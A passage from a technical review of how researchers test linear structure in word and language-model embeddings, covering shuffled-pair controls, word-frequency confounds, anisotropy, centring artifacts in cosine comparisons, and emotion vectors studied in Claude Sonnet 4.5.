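In the example above, the true cosines are 1, 1 and 1, and the shuffled ones are 1, .84 and .84. Of the nine comparisons, the true cosine is higher in six and equal in three, so the score is 7.5/9 = .83. Moving the capitals from 5 to 50 leaves the score at .83, although the gap between the two means shrinks from .11 to .001. Pairing consistency measures how often true offsets are more parallel than shuffled ones, but not by how much, so readers need both scores.

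The relations fall into four groups: inflectional (plurals and tenses), derivational ("home" to "homeless"), encyclopedic (facts such as capitals) and lexicographic (including synonyms and antonyms). To see how much concentration can arise without any relation, Fournier and colleagues also paired classes that don't belong together, such as singular nouns with past-tense verbs. The results for word2vec were as follows.

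| Measure | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concentration, true pairs | .295 | .156 | .198 | .031 |
| Concentration, same words shuffled | .111 | .088 | .170 | .015 |
| Concentration, mismatched classes within a group | .147 | .120 | .260 | .093 |
| Concentration, mismatched classes across groups | .175 | .173 | .223 | .134 |
| Pairing consistency, true pairs | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |

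Pairs of entirely random words had a concentration of .000, and all the artificial sets had a pairing consistency of about .5, as expected. In three of the four groups, at least one kind of mismatched class had a higher concentration than the true pairs. Even random words paired with the second words of encyclopedic relations had a concentration of .204, slightly above the .198 for the true pairs.

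The inflectional results are good evidence of more than a separation between two classes of words. Shuffling reduces the concentration from .295 to .111, and a true cosine is higher than a shuffled one 85% of the time. For encyclopedic relations, most of the parallelism remains after shuffling, and the true cosine is higher only 56% of the time. The pairing matters a little, but a researcher couldn't tell how little from the score of .198 alone. Lexicographic relations have low scores on both measures, probably because synonyms and antonyms are the same kinds of words as their partners, so there is no large difference between classes.

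### Other embeddings, including those of GPT-2 and BERT

Pairing consistency ranks embeddings differently from the analogy test. Numberbatch, an embedding that uses a knowledge base as well as text, was less accurate than word2vec on the analogy test in all four groups (e.g. 36% against 69% for inflections), but its pairing consistency was higher in all four.

| Embedding | Inflectional | Derivational | Encyclopedic | Lexicographic |
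|---|---|---|---|---|
| word2vec | .851 | .679 | .559 | .539 |
| GloVe | .860 | .710 | .623 | .550 |
| Numberbatch | .924 | .805 | .674 | .552 |
| BERT tokens | .821 | .632 | .569 | .517 |
| GPT-2 tokens | .651 | .732 | .513 | .508 |

The ranking of relations also depends on the measure. GloVe answered 28% of encyclopedic analogy questions correctly and 17% of derivational ones, but its pairing consistency was higher for the derivational relations. Fournier and colleagues conclude that the good analogy scores on encyclopedic facts are probably due to separate classes.

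GPT-2's scores on encyclopedic and lexicographic relations are close to chance. The scores come from its token embeddings, which no layer has processed yet, so they don't show that the model lacks the facts. The facts may emerge only in later layers, as "Warsaw" did in GPT2-Medium.

### Why true pairs are more parallel

A high pairing consistency depends on how shuffling changes the lengths of the offsets. The offsets in a set add up to the sum of the second words' vectors minus the sum of the first words' vectors, so their sum is the same for every pairing. The dot products between different offsets add up to the squared length of that sum minus the squared lengths of the individual offsets. Shuffling can therefore change the total of these dot products only by changing the offsets' lengths. In the example with three countries, the true offsets have a squared length of 25 each, the shuffled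 ones have 26, 26 and 29, and the mean dot product falls from 25 to 24.

True pairs are therefore more parallel than shuffled pairs, on average, when matched words are closer to each other than mismatched words are. The relationship is less exact with cosines than with dot products, but the reason is the same. The common step between classes makes up a larger share of a shorter offset. Consistent with this, Fournier and colleagues found that relations with high within-pair similarity also had high pairing consistency.

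So within-pair similarity matters again, but in a more useful form, because Paris must be closer to France than Beijing is. An embedding with that property has information that class membership alone could not supply about which capital goes with which country. But the property could arise simply because the vertical coordinate in the example stands for the continent, or for how often texts mention a place. If well-known countries tend to have well-known capitals, an embedding that recorded only each word's class and frequency would score above .5.

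The effect is also modest. *Paraphrases do not explain word analogies* (Fournier and Dunbar, 2021) describes the offsets as closer to perpendicular than to parallel, although more parallel than those of unmatched pairs.

### Averages that include the pair they are compared with

Researchers often report how similar each offset is to the average offset, instead of comparing offsets with one another. This makes the result look better, because each offset is part of the average. For N offsets scaled to length 1, Fournier and colleagues show that the mean cosine with the average direction is

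√(1/N + (N − 1)/N × concentration).

Even if the offsets have nothing in common and the concentration is zero, their mean cosine with their own average is 1/√N, or .14 for 50 pairs and .32 for 10. For a relation with 50 pairs and a concentration of .031, the average for the lexicographic group, the mean cosine would be .22.

The remedy is to compare each offset with the average of the others. Unrelated offsets then have a mean cosine of about zero. In the example with a concentration of .031, the mean cosine would fall from .22 to about .14 if all the offsets were equally similar to one another. It would still be well above .031, but this gap is not an artifact, because averaging many offsets cancels much of what is peculiar to each.

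### Counterfactual pairs in LLaMA-2

*The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (Park, Choe and Veitch, 2023) made directions built from word pairs important evidence about language models. It studies LLaMA-2-7B, particularly its unembedding vectors, the fixed vectors that the model compares with its last hidden state to compute the probability of each possible next token. The paper defines a concept through counterfactual pairs, which are words that differ only in the value of that concept, such as "king" and "queen". If the concept is a direction, the offset between the two words' vectors should point the same way for every pair.

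Park and colleagues tested 27 concepts, most of them from the Bigger Analogy Test Set. They could use only words that the model treats as single tokens, which ruled out "princess" ("prin" + "cess") and left small sets: 15 pairs of countries and capitals, 11 of male and female words, and four of pronouns and possessives. With so few pairs, self-inclusion would have been a serious problem, because even unrelated offsets would have had a mean cosine with their own average of .26 for 15 pairs and .50 for four. Park and colleagues avoided this by leaving each pair out when they computed the direction to compare it with. They also rescaled the space, in effect whitening the vocabulary so that it varies equally in all directions.

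For 26 of the 27 concepts, the offsets of the concept's word pairs aligned with its direction much more than those of the comparison pairs did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its part, such as "bus" and "seats".

The comparison pairs were 100,000 pairs of words drawn at random from the vocabulary. This is the weakest baseline in the word2vec study, the one with a concentration of zero. It shows that not just any two words would do, but the result could still come from the words belonging to two separate classes. The measure that Park and colleagues used barely depends on how the words are paired. The average offset equals the average capital minus the average country, so matching Austria with Paris and France with Vienna would give exactly the same direction and the same mean projection of the offsets onto it. Leaving one pair out makes the measure depend slightly on the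 pairing, again through the lengths of the offsets. The one failure is consistent with the measure detecting separate classes, since words for parts are usually words for things as well and may not form a separate class.

How much this matters depends on the concept. For "male to female" or "English to French", the claim is that a direction distinguishes two classes of words in the model, so we should expect a step from one class to the other. Shuffling is the wrong control for that claim because it leaves the classes intact. A better control would swap the two words within randomly chosen pairs, which mixes the classes. The name "country to capital", however, suggests a relation between particular words. For that concept, the published comparison supports only the claim that the model distinguishes countries from capitals.

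Park and colleagues also changed the model's output by adding a vector derived from the male-to-female direction to the last hidden state for "Long live the", which the model would complete with "king". "Queen" became the most likely next word, followed at higher strengths by words such as "lady" and "woman". The balance between "king" and "King" hardly changed. This is evidence that the direction affects gender in the output and has little effect on capitalization, which a histogram of offsets could not show. It is again evidence about classes, because shuffling the pairs would not have changed the direction.

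The pairs also don't isolate the intended concept. *Toward a Flexible Framework for Linear Representation Hypothesis Using Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (2025) points out that one pair of tokens can correspond to several concepts. About 90% of LLaMA-2's training text is English, so "April" and "avril" differ in frequency as well as in language. Shuffling can't detect this because every French word stays on the French side.

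### Pairs of prompts

Much work on language models uses pairs of texts instead of pairs of words, for example the same question with an honest and a dishonest answer. Researchers subtract the hidden states within each pair and average the differences. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025) observes that this average is the shift that moves the mean of one set onto the mean of the other. It is therefore the difference of means described earlier, and it is the same however the texts are paired.

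Writing the texts in pairs is still useful, because if both sets contain the same questions, the topics cancel when one mean is subtracted from the other. But getting the direction from matched pairs isn't evidence that each pair differs along it. To show that, a researcher would have to compare each pair's difference with the direction computed from the other pairs.

One alternative is to take the first principal component of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. This does depend on the pairing, but if every pair differed by exactly the same vector, the differences would not vary at all, so the component could not recover that vector. The same paper finds that with real data the component often doesn't match the shift between the two sets.

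### Stronger and weaker comparisons since 2025

Researchers still use the original test. *Revisiting Word Embeddings in the LLM Era* (Mahajan, Freestone and colleagues, 2025) ran it on the same 40 relations, excluding the question words but without adding shuffled pairs. OpenAI's ADA-002 embeddings got 41% right, word2vec 32% and LLaMA3-8B 5%. The paper concludes that the best embeddings from large models beat the classical ones at analogies. Given the Numberbatch case, it is hard to say whether those differences reflect relations, classes or closeness, and the 5% is poor evidence that LLaMA3 lacks the relations.

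Lee and colleagues report that formal statistical tests of linear representation remain relatively rare. Tests that shuffle word pairs often mix up the word classes too. Guo, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Compositionality of Classic and State-of-the-Art Embeddings*, listed the suffixes of 15,342 words and measured how well the lists correlated with word2vec vectors. The correlation fell sharply when they reassigned the lists at random among all the words. This shows, as they claimed, that the vectors carry information about suffixes. It doesn't test whether a suffix shifts each word in the same way, because a shuffled word no longer belongs to the right class. *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs* (2026) applied a similar control to DeepSeek-V3. It compared the neighbourhoods of sentences with those of their paraphrases, and found that the similarity dropped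 to about zero when the sentences were shuffled across the whole batch. Shuffling only among sentences on the same topic would have been a harder test.

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, found the effect of separate classes in Meta's translation model NLLB-200. The study took 101 basic concepts in 135 languages and tested whether the offset between two concepts is the same in every language. Each class here is the set of translations of one concept. The mean cosine of the offsets had a correlation of .84 with the distance between the two classes, as we would expect from the example with countries and capitals. Semantically related concept pairs still had more consistent offsets than control pairs after an adjustment for distance. Mathewson also subtracted the average for each concept and for each language, which removes the step between classes.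 What remained was coupled for the related concepts (.17) but not for the controls (.00). So some of the alignment depends on which words are paired, but the raw cosines greatly exaggerate how much.

*The Geometry of Contextual Relations* (2026) provides a closer counterpart to shuffling within a class. It examined how models retrieve facts stated in a prompt, such as what each of several people eats, and derived vectors for the order in which the prompt mentions people, separately for six relations. Vectors for the same order had cosines of .79 to .96 across relations, while vectors for different orders had cosines of .18 to .38. Comparing the same-order cosines with zero would therefore have overstated the result, but the gap between the two ranges is wide. When the researchers used the vector from "eats", rescaled to the right length, to change the model's answers, it performed within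 five percentage points of each relation's own vector.

The distinction between classes and pairs also appears in a different method, used for facts that a model learned in training. Researchers fit a linear map plus a constant, rather than adding one offset, to get from the hidden state for a subject ("China") to the model's answer ("Beijing"). Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, note that the constant is an average answer. Unless the part that depends on the subject is scaled up, the constant dominates and the map gives much the same answer for every subject. With the scaling, the map matched the answers of OLMo-3-7B for 87.5% of country-capital pairs but only 7.5% of person-father pairs.

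Rohweder and colleagues tested whether "capital of" is a linear relation and "father of" is not by building a readout that never used the relation. It used the neutral prompt "is known for" to rank the words that the model associates with each subject. The higher the readout ranked the model's answers, the better the linear map tended to work, with a rank correlation of .74 across 28 relations. The map may therefore succeed for capitals largely because "Beijing" is already prominent in the hidden state for "China", which is a form of within-pair similarity. The exceptions often involve classes. For people and their universities, the map did better than the readout predicted, but the model's first token was "University" for 54 of the 91 people, and a map that always gave that token would have been right for all 54.

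## Word frequency and other surface properties

Shuffling word pairs can't detect a property that separates the two sides, such as frequency, which differs between "April" and "avril". Frequency is the best-studied confound of this kind. It affects word embeddings so strongly that embeddings trained on text with its words in random order can show a gender bias.

### How frequency gets into vectors

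Training changes a word's embedding mainly when the word occurs, so common words receive many more updates than rare ones. Valentini, Sosa and colleagues (2022), in *Investigating the Frequency Distortion of Word Embeddings*, tested whether this affects the geometry. They trained word2vec, GloVe and FastText (a similar method that also uses fragments of words) on the English Wikipedia, then on a copy with its words in random order. Shuffling preserves each word's frequency but removes any information its neighbours carry about its meaning. In the shuffled copy, words with more than about 10,000 occurrences had high cosines with one another. If frequency had no effect, the average cosine would be the same for common and rare words. Cosines depended on frequency under all 78 combinations of training settings, and position along each of the two directions in which the word2vec vectors varied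 most was related to frequency.

One proposed explanation for how frequency affects word vectors is that rare words stay close to their random starting points, while common words appear beside so many random neighbours that the neighbours' effects average out, leaving little in the vectors except frequency.

Mu and Viswanath (2017), in *All-but-the-Top*, had already found such directions in embeddings of ordinary text. Every set of embeddings they tested had a large average vector, between a sixth and a half as long as a typical word vector. In word2vec, the average vector had length 0.69 and a typical word vector had length 2.04. The mean dot product of two randomly chosen words is the squared length of the average vector, so even unrelated words would have a cosine of about (0.69/2.04)² = 0.11. After they subtracted the average, a few directions accounted for much of the remaining length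 of most vectors. A word's position along the top two directions visibly varied with its frequency.

They therefore removed these directions as well, three from word2vec and two from GloVe. They tested the resulting vectors on seven sets of word pairs that people had rated for similarity. The rank correlation between cosines and ratings, scaled so that 100 is perfect agreement, rose by an average of 1.0 points for word2vec and 2.4 for GloVe, though on one set GloVe's fell from 77.0 to 74.4. Analogy accuracy rose by only 0.4 points, probably because subtracting one word's vector from another's already cancels much of what they share. The gains suggest that the removed directions made cosine a worse measure of meaning, but not that they contained only frequency information.

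### Frequent words in BERT

Frequent words looked too similar to one another in the shuffled Wikipedia, but in BERT they look too different. *Problems with Cosine as a Measure of Embedding Similarity* (Zhou, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2022) used 5,423 pairs of sentences that share a word. Experts had labelled whether the word had the same meaning in both sentences ("avoid the company of gamblers", "avoided the ball") or different meanings ("carry your camping gear", "sound carries well over water"). For each pair, Zhou and colleagues computed the cosine between BERT's vectors for the word in its two contexts.

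More frequent words had lower cosines. Frequency explained 13% of the variation in cosine among pairs that experts had labeled as having the same meaning, and 14% among the others. Because every pair within a group had the same label, differences in meaning can't easily explain the trend. It also remained after controls for number of senses, part of speech and word form. When Zhou and colleagues counted every pair with a cosine above 0.8 as having the same meaning, 25% of the pairs in the most frequent tenth qualified, compared with 54% according to the experts.

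One possible reason is that the vectors for common words are more spread out. Zhou and colleagues took ten occurrences of each of 39,621 words and found the smallest ball containing each word's ten vectors. The ball's radius correlated at .62 with the logarithm of the word's frequency. A wider spread would tend to lower the cosine between two occurrences of a word, though the cosine also depends on how the vectors are distributed inside the ball.

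Researchers can't assume that word frequency always changes cosine similarity in the same direction. They have to measure the direction for each model, and it may also depend on whether they are comparing different words or different uses of one word.

### Bias scores that follow frequency

A common score for gender bias is a word's average cosine similarity with female words ("she", "woman", "daughter") minus its average with male words. Valentini, Fernandez Slezak and colleagues (2023), in *The Undesirable Dependence on Frequency of Gender Bias Metrics*, computed this score for about 222,000 words from Wikipedia. Frequent words leaned male on average in both word2vec and GloVe, and rare words leaned female in GloVe.

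Frequent words might really occur in more male contexts. To check, the researchers shuffled the text five times, retrained the embeddings and averaged the scores. Frequent words still leaned male, even though shuffling had removed any meaningful context. The researchers suspect this is because the reference words differ in frequency, with "he" occurring 11.8 million times in the corpus and "she" 3.5 million. A score computed directly from counts, the logarithm of how much likelier a word is to appear near female words than near male ones, showed no clear trend with frequency, though it leaned slightly male throughout.

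In the 2022 experiments, Valentini, Sosa and colleagues changed the frequency of one reference word, "he", by deleting random sentences that contained it. Its count fell from about 12 million to 10,000, while the count of "she" stayed almost constant. Because the deletions were random, the typical contexts of "he" did not change. In GloVe, frequent words still moved towards the more common pronoun and rare words towards the rarer one. When "he" was rare enough, "war" and "battle" scored as more female than "hostess". Changing only the frequency of "poor" had similar effects on a score contrasting "rich" with "poor".

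An effect like this can change a conclusion about society. In *Negative Associations in Word Embeddings Predict anti-Black Bias Across Regions* (2022), van Loon, Giorgi and colleagues used 1.12 billion tweets from 214 US metropolitan areas. They trained one word2vec model on a sample from all areas, then continued its training separately on 500,000 tweets from each. An area's bias score was higher when its embedding more strongly associated typically white names with pleasant words and typically Black names with unpleasant ones. They compared the scores with surveys, psychological tests and segregation data for the same areas. The table gives standardised regression coefficients, with asterisks marking those significantly different from zero.

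| Outcome | No controls | Income, education, region etc. | Black share of population | Relative frequency of Black names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit bias | .23* | .22* | .12* | .06 |
| Explicit bias | .23* | .14* | .16* | .10 |
| Racial resentment | −.19* | −.10* | −.09 | −.05 |
| Opposition to affirmative action | −.23* | −.18* | −.12 | −.08 |
| Residential segregation | −.19* | −.12* | −.12 | −.12 |

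All five relationships remained significant with the usual social controls, but none did when name frequency was the only control. Van Loon and colleagues conclude that the score mostly measured how rare Black names were, since embeddings tend to place rare words near negative ones. The figures for implicit bias support this well, but those for segregation are less clear because the coefficient was −.12 with either set of controls.

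### Narrow cones and dominant entries

Another problem is that nearly all hidden states may point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. In *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, Ethayarajh (2019) measured the average cosine between randomly chosen words in GPT-2 and found that it was about .6 in layers 2 to 8 and close to 1 in the last layer. If random words had an average cosine of .99, two uses of "dog" with a cosine of .95 would be less alike than random words. Ethayarajh therefore subtracts the average for random pairs in the same layer from every cosine.

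In *All Bark and No Bite*, Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) traced the cone to a few entries of the vectors. A cosine is a sum with one term per entry, so they could calculate how much each entry contributes. In GPT-2's last layer, three of the 768 entries supplied 97% of the average cosine. In two late layers of XLNet, another model from 2019, a single entry supplied 99% or more.

These entries also affected which words looked similar. When the researchers removed one entry from BERT's layer 11, the new cosines explained less than 5% of the variation in the old ones. Yet setting the dominant entries to zero in the last layer of GPT-2 or XLNet barely changed the models' predictions. The values of these entries depended heavily on whether a token was a full stop or came first in the text. A cosine between two raw hidden states could therefore mostly reflect punctuation and position, and be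 a poor guide to what the model uses.

The simplest correction is to standardise each entry by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This improved agreement with human similarity ratings in almost all layers of the four models tested. Subtracting only the mean was not enough in the last layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the dominant entries also varied widely. Subtracting only the mean can also make unrelated directions look opposed.

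### Frequency in later language models

Those four models are old, but later ones also show frequency effects. *Vocabulary Embeddings Organize Linguistic Structure Early in Language Model Training* (Papadimitriou and Prince, 2025) tracked the token embeddings of the open models Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B across 339 checkpoints saved during training. In Pythia, the embeddings' agreement with human similarity ratings was close to its final level after about 10,000 of about 142,000 training steps. Their agreement with frequency rank rose until the end of training, so words of similar frequency kept moving closer together after the measured semantic structure had mostly settled.

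They also compared the final arrangement of the 1,000 most common words with their random arrangement at the start of training. Only the top 100 had lost all trace of it. So some of the geometry among less common words is left over from initialisation and has nothing to do with language.

Sampling error may help explain why models' representations differ more for rare words. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, counted how many of each word's ten nearest neighbours two models shared. The overlap was smaller for rarer words, and the drop was roughly proportional to 1/√frequency, as one would expect if rare words' vectors contained more sampling error. The largest model tested had four billion parameters, far fewer than the leading models have. In models up to that size, an odd neighbour of a rare word may reflect noise rather than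 the model's concept of the word.

Rare words also tend to be longer, and models more often split them into several tokens, so the hidden state at the last token may belong to a fragment, such as "cess" in "princess". Bangachev and colleagues repeated their test using only words that every model treats as one token, and again within a single part of speech, and the trend remained. Other studies need similar checks. Word length can form its own direction, as it does among sparse-autoencoder features, and so can topic. If the true statements in a dataset are mostly about geography and the false ones mostly about medicine, the difference of means will partly point from medicine to geography.

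Frequency may also affect whether a model represents a relation linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) studied 24 factual relations in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For each relation they fitted a linear map from subject to answer, the same kind of map that worked for capitals but not for fathers. They scored each map by using it to edit one subject's hidden state and checking whether the model then gave another subject's answer, such as saying that Miles Davis plays the guitar. They also counted how often each subject and its answer appeared in the same stretch of training text.

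In OLMo-7B, the score correlated more strongly with the average number of co-occurrences (.82) than with the frequency of the subject (.66) or the answer (.59) alone. Average scores exceeded .9 once a relation's pairs had co-occurred about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B, even early in training. Merullo and colleagues report that linear maps form consistently above these counts but can also form below them.

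Frequency is not necessarily an artifact here, since repeated exposure may be how a model acquires the structure, but it still confounds comparisons between relations. In OLMo-7B, the relation between stars and their constellations scored only 44%, and the pairs had co-occurred about 21 times on average. That rarity could explain the low score even if the model treats astronomy no differently from geography. The model answered 84% of the questions correctly when the prompt included examples, so the low score does not mean that it lacked the facts.

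### Why antonym pairs are exposed

Researchers often define an axis by a pair of opposites, such as "good" minus "bad", and score other words by their position along it. Some have used as many as 32 such axes at once. The two opposites usually differ in frequency as well as meaning, and linguists and psychologists have described two reasons for this.

Opposites such as "tall" and "short" can differ in markedness. "How tall is she?" is neutral, while "How short is she?" suggests that she is short. Linguists call "tall" the unmarked word because it can name the whole scale. Joseph Greenberg, in *Language Universals* (1966), treated higher frequency as typical of unmarked forms. The marked word also often contains an extra piece, such as the "un" in "unhappy", which makes it longer and more likely to need several tokens.

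The other is the Pollyanna effect. In *The Pollyanna Hypothesis* (1969), the psychologists Jerry Boucher and Charles Osgood proposed that people everywhere use positive words more often than negative ones. Van Loon and colleagues, citing a 2015 study by Dodds and colleagues for the same tendency, use it to explain why rare names end up near unpleasant words.

Suppose each word's vector has a component along a frequency direction, proportional to the logarithm of the word's frequency. If "good" is four times as common as "bad", then "good" minus "bad" has a frequency component proportional to log 4. "Happy" minus "unhappy" and "strong" minus "weak" would have a frequency component too. Averaging over many pairs would not remove it, because it has the same sign in most of them. These differences would then be partly parallel even if positivity had no direction of its own.

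A shared frequency component would also make different axes look related. If two axes of length 1 each had a component of 0.5 along the frequency direction and were otherwise unrelated, their cosine would be 0.25. That is far higher than unrelated directions produce in thousands of dimensions, so a researcher might mistake it for a link between two concepts.

Positive words tend to be more common than negative ones, so an axis that measured only frequency would still correlate with people's ratings of how pleasant words are. Comparing the axis with those ratings therefore doesn't rule out frequency, and neither does shuffling the pairs. A better check would include pairs whose negative member is more common, such as "peace" and "war". If "peace" minus "war" still points the same way as "good" minus "bad", frequency is unlikely to be the reason.

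### Removing the effect of frequency

The most direct remedy is to match each word on one side with a word of similar frequency, length and token count on the other, then repeat the measurement. In *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations*, Osman, Baroni and Macocco (2026) estimated intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of independent ways in which a set of vectors varies, for nouns and prepositions in Qwen3-8B. Nouns had higher intrinsic dimension in nearly every layer, but the sample had over 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When they used 25 words of each kind, with similar frequencies and 400 occurrences of each word, prepositions had higher intrinsic dimension.

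Matching may also have changed what the estimate measures. The estimate depends on distances to each vector's 64th and 128th nearest neighbours. With 400 occurrences per word, those neighbours can all be other uses of the same word, so the estimate reflects how much a word varies with context. With about four occurrences per noun, most of the neighbours must be different nouns. The unmatched figure for nouns therefore depends more on the variety of nouns, and the reversal doesn't make it wrong as a measure of that variety.

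When matching would discard too many words, researchers can use regression. They predict each word's score from its log frequency, length and token count, then test whether adding the concept improves the prediction. This works only if the effects of these properties have the form that the regression assumes. Zhou and colleagues predicted human similarity ratings from BERT's cosines and explained 44.3% of the variation. Adding frequency raised this to 44.6%, and they concluded that a linear correction could not fix the problem. *Word Embedding for Social Sciences* (2022), a survey, describes changing the cosine formula by discounting the vector lengths in its denominator according to the words' frequency. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Word Similarity*, replace the cosine. They train a classifier to recognise words from BERT's vectors and treat two words as similar if the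 classifier confuses them. On one set of ratings, this raised the correlation with human judgement from .54 to .67, although that does not show that the measure is free of frequency effects.

Projection removes frequency from the vectors themselves. One first finds a frequency direction f of length 1, for instance by fitting a linear probe that predicts log frequency. Each vector or axis a then becomes

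a′ = a − (a · f) f,

where a · f is the dot product. This removes only what lies along f, so a curved relationship with frequency would partly remain. Mu and Viswanath's method also works by projection, but it removes the directions of greatest variation without testing what each one contains.

Partial correlation leaves the vectors alone and adjusts the result. If r(x, y) is the correlation between the axis scores x and the human ratings y, and z is log frequency, the partial correlation is

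(r(x, y) − r(x, z) r(y, z)) / √((1 − r(x, z)²)(1 − r(y, z)²)).

Suppose the scores correlate at .5 with the ratings and .6 with frequency, and the ratings correlate at .4 with frequency. The partial correlation between scores and ratings, controlling for frequency, is (.5 − .24) / √(.64 × .84) = .35, so frequency could account for part, but not all, of the original .5.

All these methods can remove too much. If people use positive words more often because the words are positive, controlling for frequency also removes some of the meaning. For example, if a true good-to-bad axis has a cosine of .6 with the frequency direction, projecting out that direction removes 36% of the axis's squared length. Papadimitriou and Prince have the same difficulty separating frequency from grammatical role. The embeddings of words such as "the" and "of" settle early in training, but these words are both very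 common and grammatical, so they can't tell from the experiment which property is responsible.

Black names appear more often in tweets from areas where Black people are a larger share of the population, and that share explains over half of the variation between areas. If prejudice also depends on that share, controlling for name frequency removes some of the real variation in prejudice. The loss of significance under this control is good evidence that the bias score adds little to a count of names, but weaker evidence that the way people write is unrelated to prejudice. Deleting sentences at random and retraining avoids this problem because it changes a word's frequency without changing what people say about it, but it is usually too expensive for a large language model.

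### When a correlation survives the controls

A correlation that remains after controlling for frequency may still be due to frequency, because researchers seldom know how often a model saw each word. Papadimitriou and Prince used counts from C4, a public collection of web text, for both of their models. Suppose the axis scores and the ratings each correlate at .7 with true frequency and are otherwise unrelated, so that they correlate at .49 with each other. If the available counts correlate at .9 with true frequency, the partial correlation will be .15 instead of zero, which would be highly significant with 1,000 words. A small remaining correlation is therefore weak evidence for a concept, while a large one is better evidence if the researchers also checked length, token count and topic.

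Even a large remainder supports only the claim that the vectors carry information about the concept, not that the model uses the difference. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) describe a structural difference with no detectable effect on the computation. They had five Pythia models copy tokens from earlier in a sequence. For each of four token frequency bands, they searched each model for a circuit, a small set of internal connections that is enough for the task. The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections found with one band also worked for the others. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.

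## When two feature directions count as opposites

A cosine near −1 between two feature directions doesn't by itself show that the model represents the two concepts as opposites, though researchers often interpret it that way. Controlling for word frequency isn't enough to justify the inference, because the angle also depends on what researchers subtract when they compute the directions. One common procedure gives exactly −1 for any two concepts, even unrelated ones.

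### What each construction produces

Researchers compute a difference-of-means direction by subtracting a reference from a concept's average hidden state. The table shows the cosine to expect between the directions of two unrelated concepts.

| Reference subtracted from each concept's average | Cosine between unrelated concepts |
|---|---|
| None, if the averages point in independent random directions | about 0 |
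| None, if all the averages share a large component | close to 1 |
| The joint average of the two concepts | exactly −1 |
| The average of n concepts | −1/(n − 1) on average |
| The same neutral average for both | about .5 |

Independent directions have a cosine near 0 because the positive and negative terms in their dot product mostly cancel. In d dimensions, the cosine typically has a magnitude of about 1/√d, or .015 for vectors with 4,608 entries. Hidden states usually have much higher raw cosines because they are anisotropic.

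If two classes are the same size and have averages a and b, their joint average is the midpoint, (a + b)/2. Subtracting it from a leaves (a − b)/2, and subtracting it from b leaves (b − a)/2, which is the same vector with its sign reversed. For example, (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of .98, but subtracting their midpoint, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a cosine of −1. For classes of unequal size, *The Geometry Of Conceptors In Neural-Activation Spaces* (Triantafyllopoulos, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that the centred averages are q(a − b) and −p(a − b), where p is the share of examples in the first class and q = 1 − p is the share in the second. These vectors differ in length but still point in opposite directions.

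With n > 2 concepts, the centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length is the sum of the n squared lengths and the n(n − 1) dot products between different vectors. If every vector has length 1 and the average cosine between different vectors is c, then 0 = n + n(n − 1)c, so c = −1/(n − 1). That is −.5 for three concepts, −.14 for eight and −.006 for 171.

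Some researchers instead compare each concept with the average of the others. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight emotions in two small Qwen2.5 models. Subtracting the average of the other seven emotions gives a vector that points in the same direction as subtracting the average of all eight, but is 8/7 as long.

Centring can change how we interpret a whole set of results. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) compared eight emotions using features from a sparse autoencoder and found an average cosine of .88 at one layer. Even the least similar pair, love and betrayal, had a cosine of .82. Suppose that all eight vectors had the same length and were equally similar to their average. Subtracting that average would turn .82 into about −.71, and the mean cosine would fall from .88 to about −.14, its value for any eight centred vectors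 of equal length. The order of the pairs would stay the same, so love and betrayal would still be the least similar pair, but they would look opposed instead of alike.

A shared neutral reference has the reverse effect. Let r be the neutral average, and suppose that a, b and r all have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, as unrelated vectors in many dimensions nearly are. The dot product of a − r and b − r is then r · r = 1, and both vectors have squared length 2, so their cosine is .5. The two concepts look related only because both directions start from the same point. If r had length .5, the cosine would be .2, and if it had length 2, the cosine would be .8. A negative cosine is surprising in this design because it occurs only if r lies inside the sphere that has a and b at opposite ends of a diameter.

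### Emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5

The most extensive study of emotion directions comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) listed 171 emotion words and had Claude Sonnet 4.5, a 2025 model, write 12 short stories on each of 100 topics for every emotion, 205,200 in total. They then ran the model on each story and averaged its hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. For each emotion, they averaged these values across its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions.

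They also tried to remove variation unrelated to emotion. They ran the model on neutral transcripts, found the directions in which those hidden states varied most, and projected out enough of them to account for half the variation. Unless stated otherwise, the results below come from a layer about two thirds of the way through the model.

There is good evidence that the vectors carry information about emotional meaning. In one test, a user says they feel great after taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a painkiller that is dangerous at the higher dose. The messages differ by one digit, but in late layers the hidden states lay further along the "terrified" vector for the higher dose. Sofroniew and colleagues stress that this does not imply that the model feels anything.

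Vectors for similar emotions, such as fear and anxiety, had high cosines, while those for joy and sadness had a negative one. When the researchers used k-means to sort the vectors into ten groups of nearby vectors, one group contained joy and excitement, another sadness and grief, and a third anger and hostility. The first principal component explained 26% of the variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. For the 45 emotions that people had rated in an earlier psychological study, positions along it correlated at .81 with valence, or how pleasant an emotion is. The second component explained 15% of the variance and correlated at .66 with arousal, or how intense an emotion is.

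Sofroniew and colleagues did not find this surprising. They expected that a simple embedding model applied to the stories, or even to the emotion words themselves, might give a similar structure, and they treated the geometry as a sanity check.

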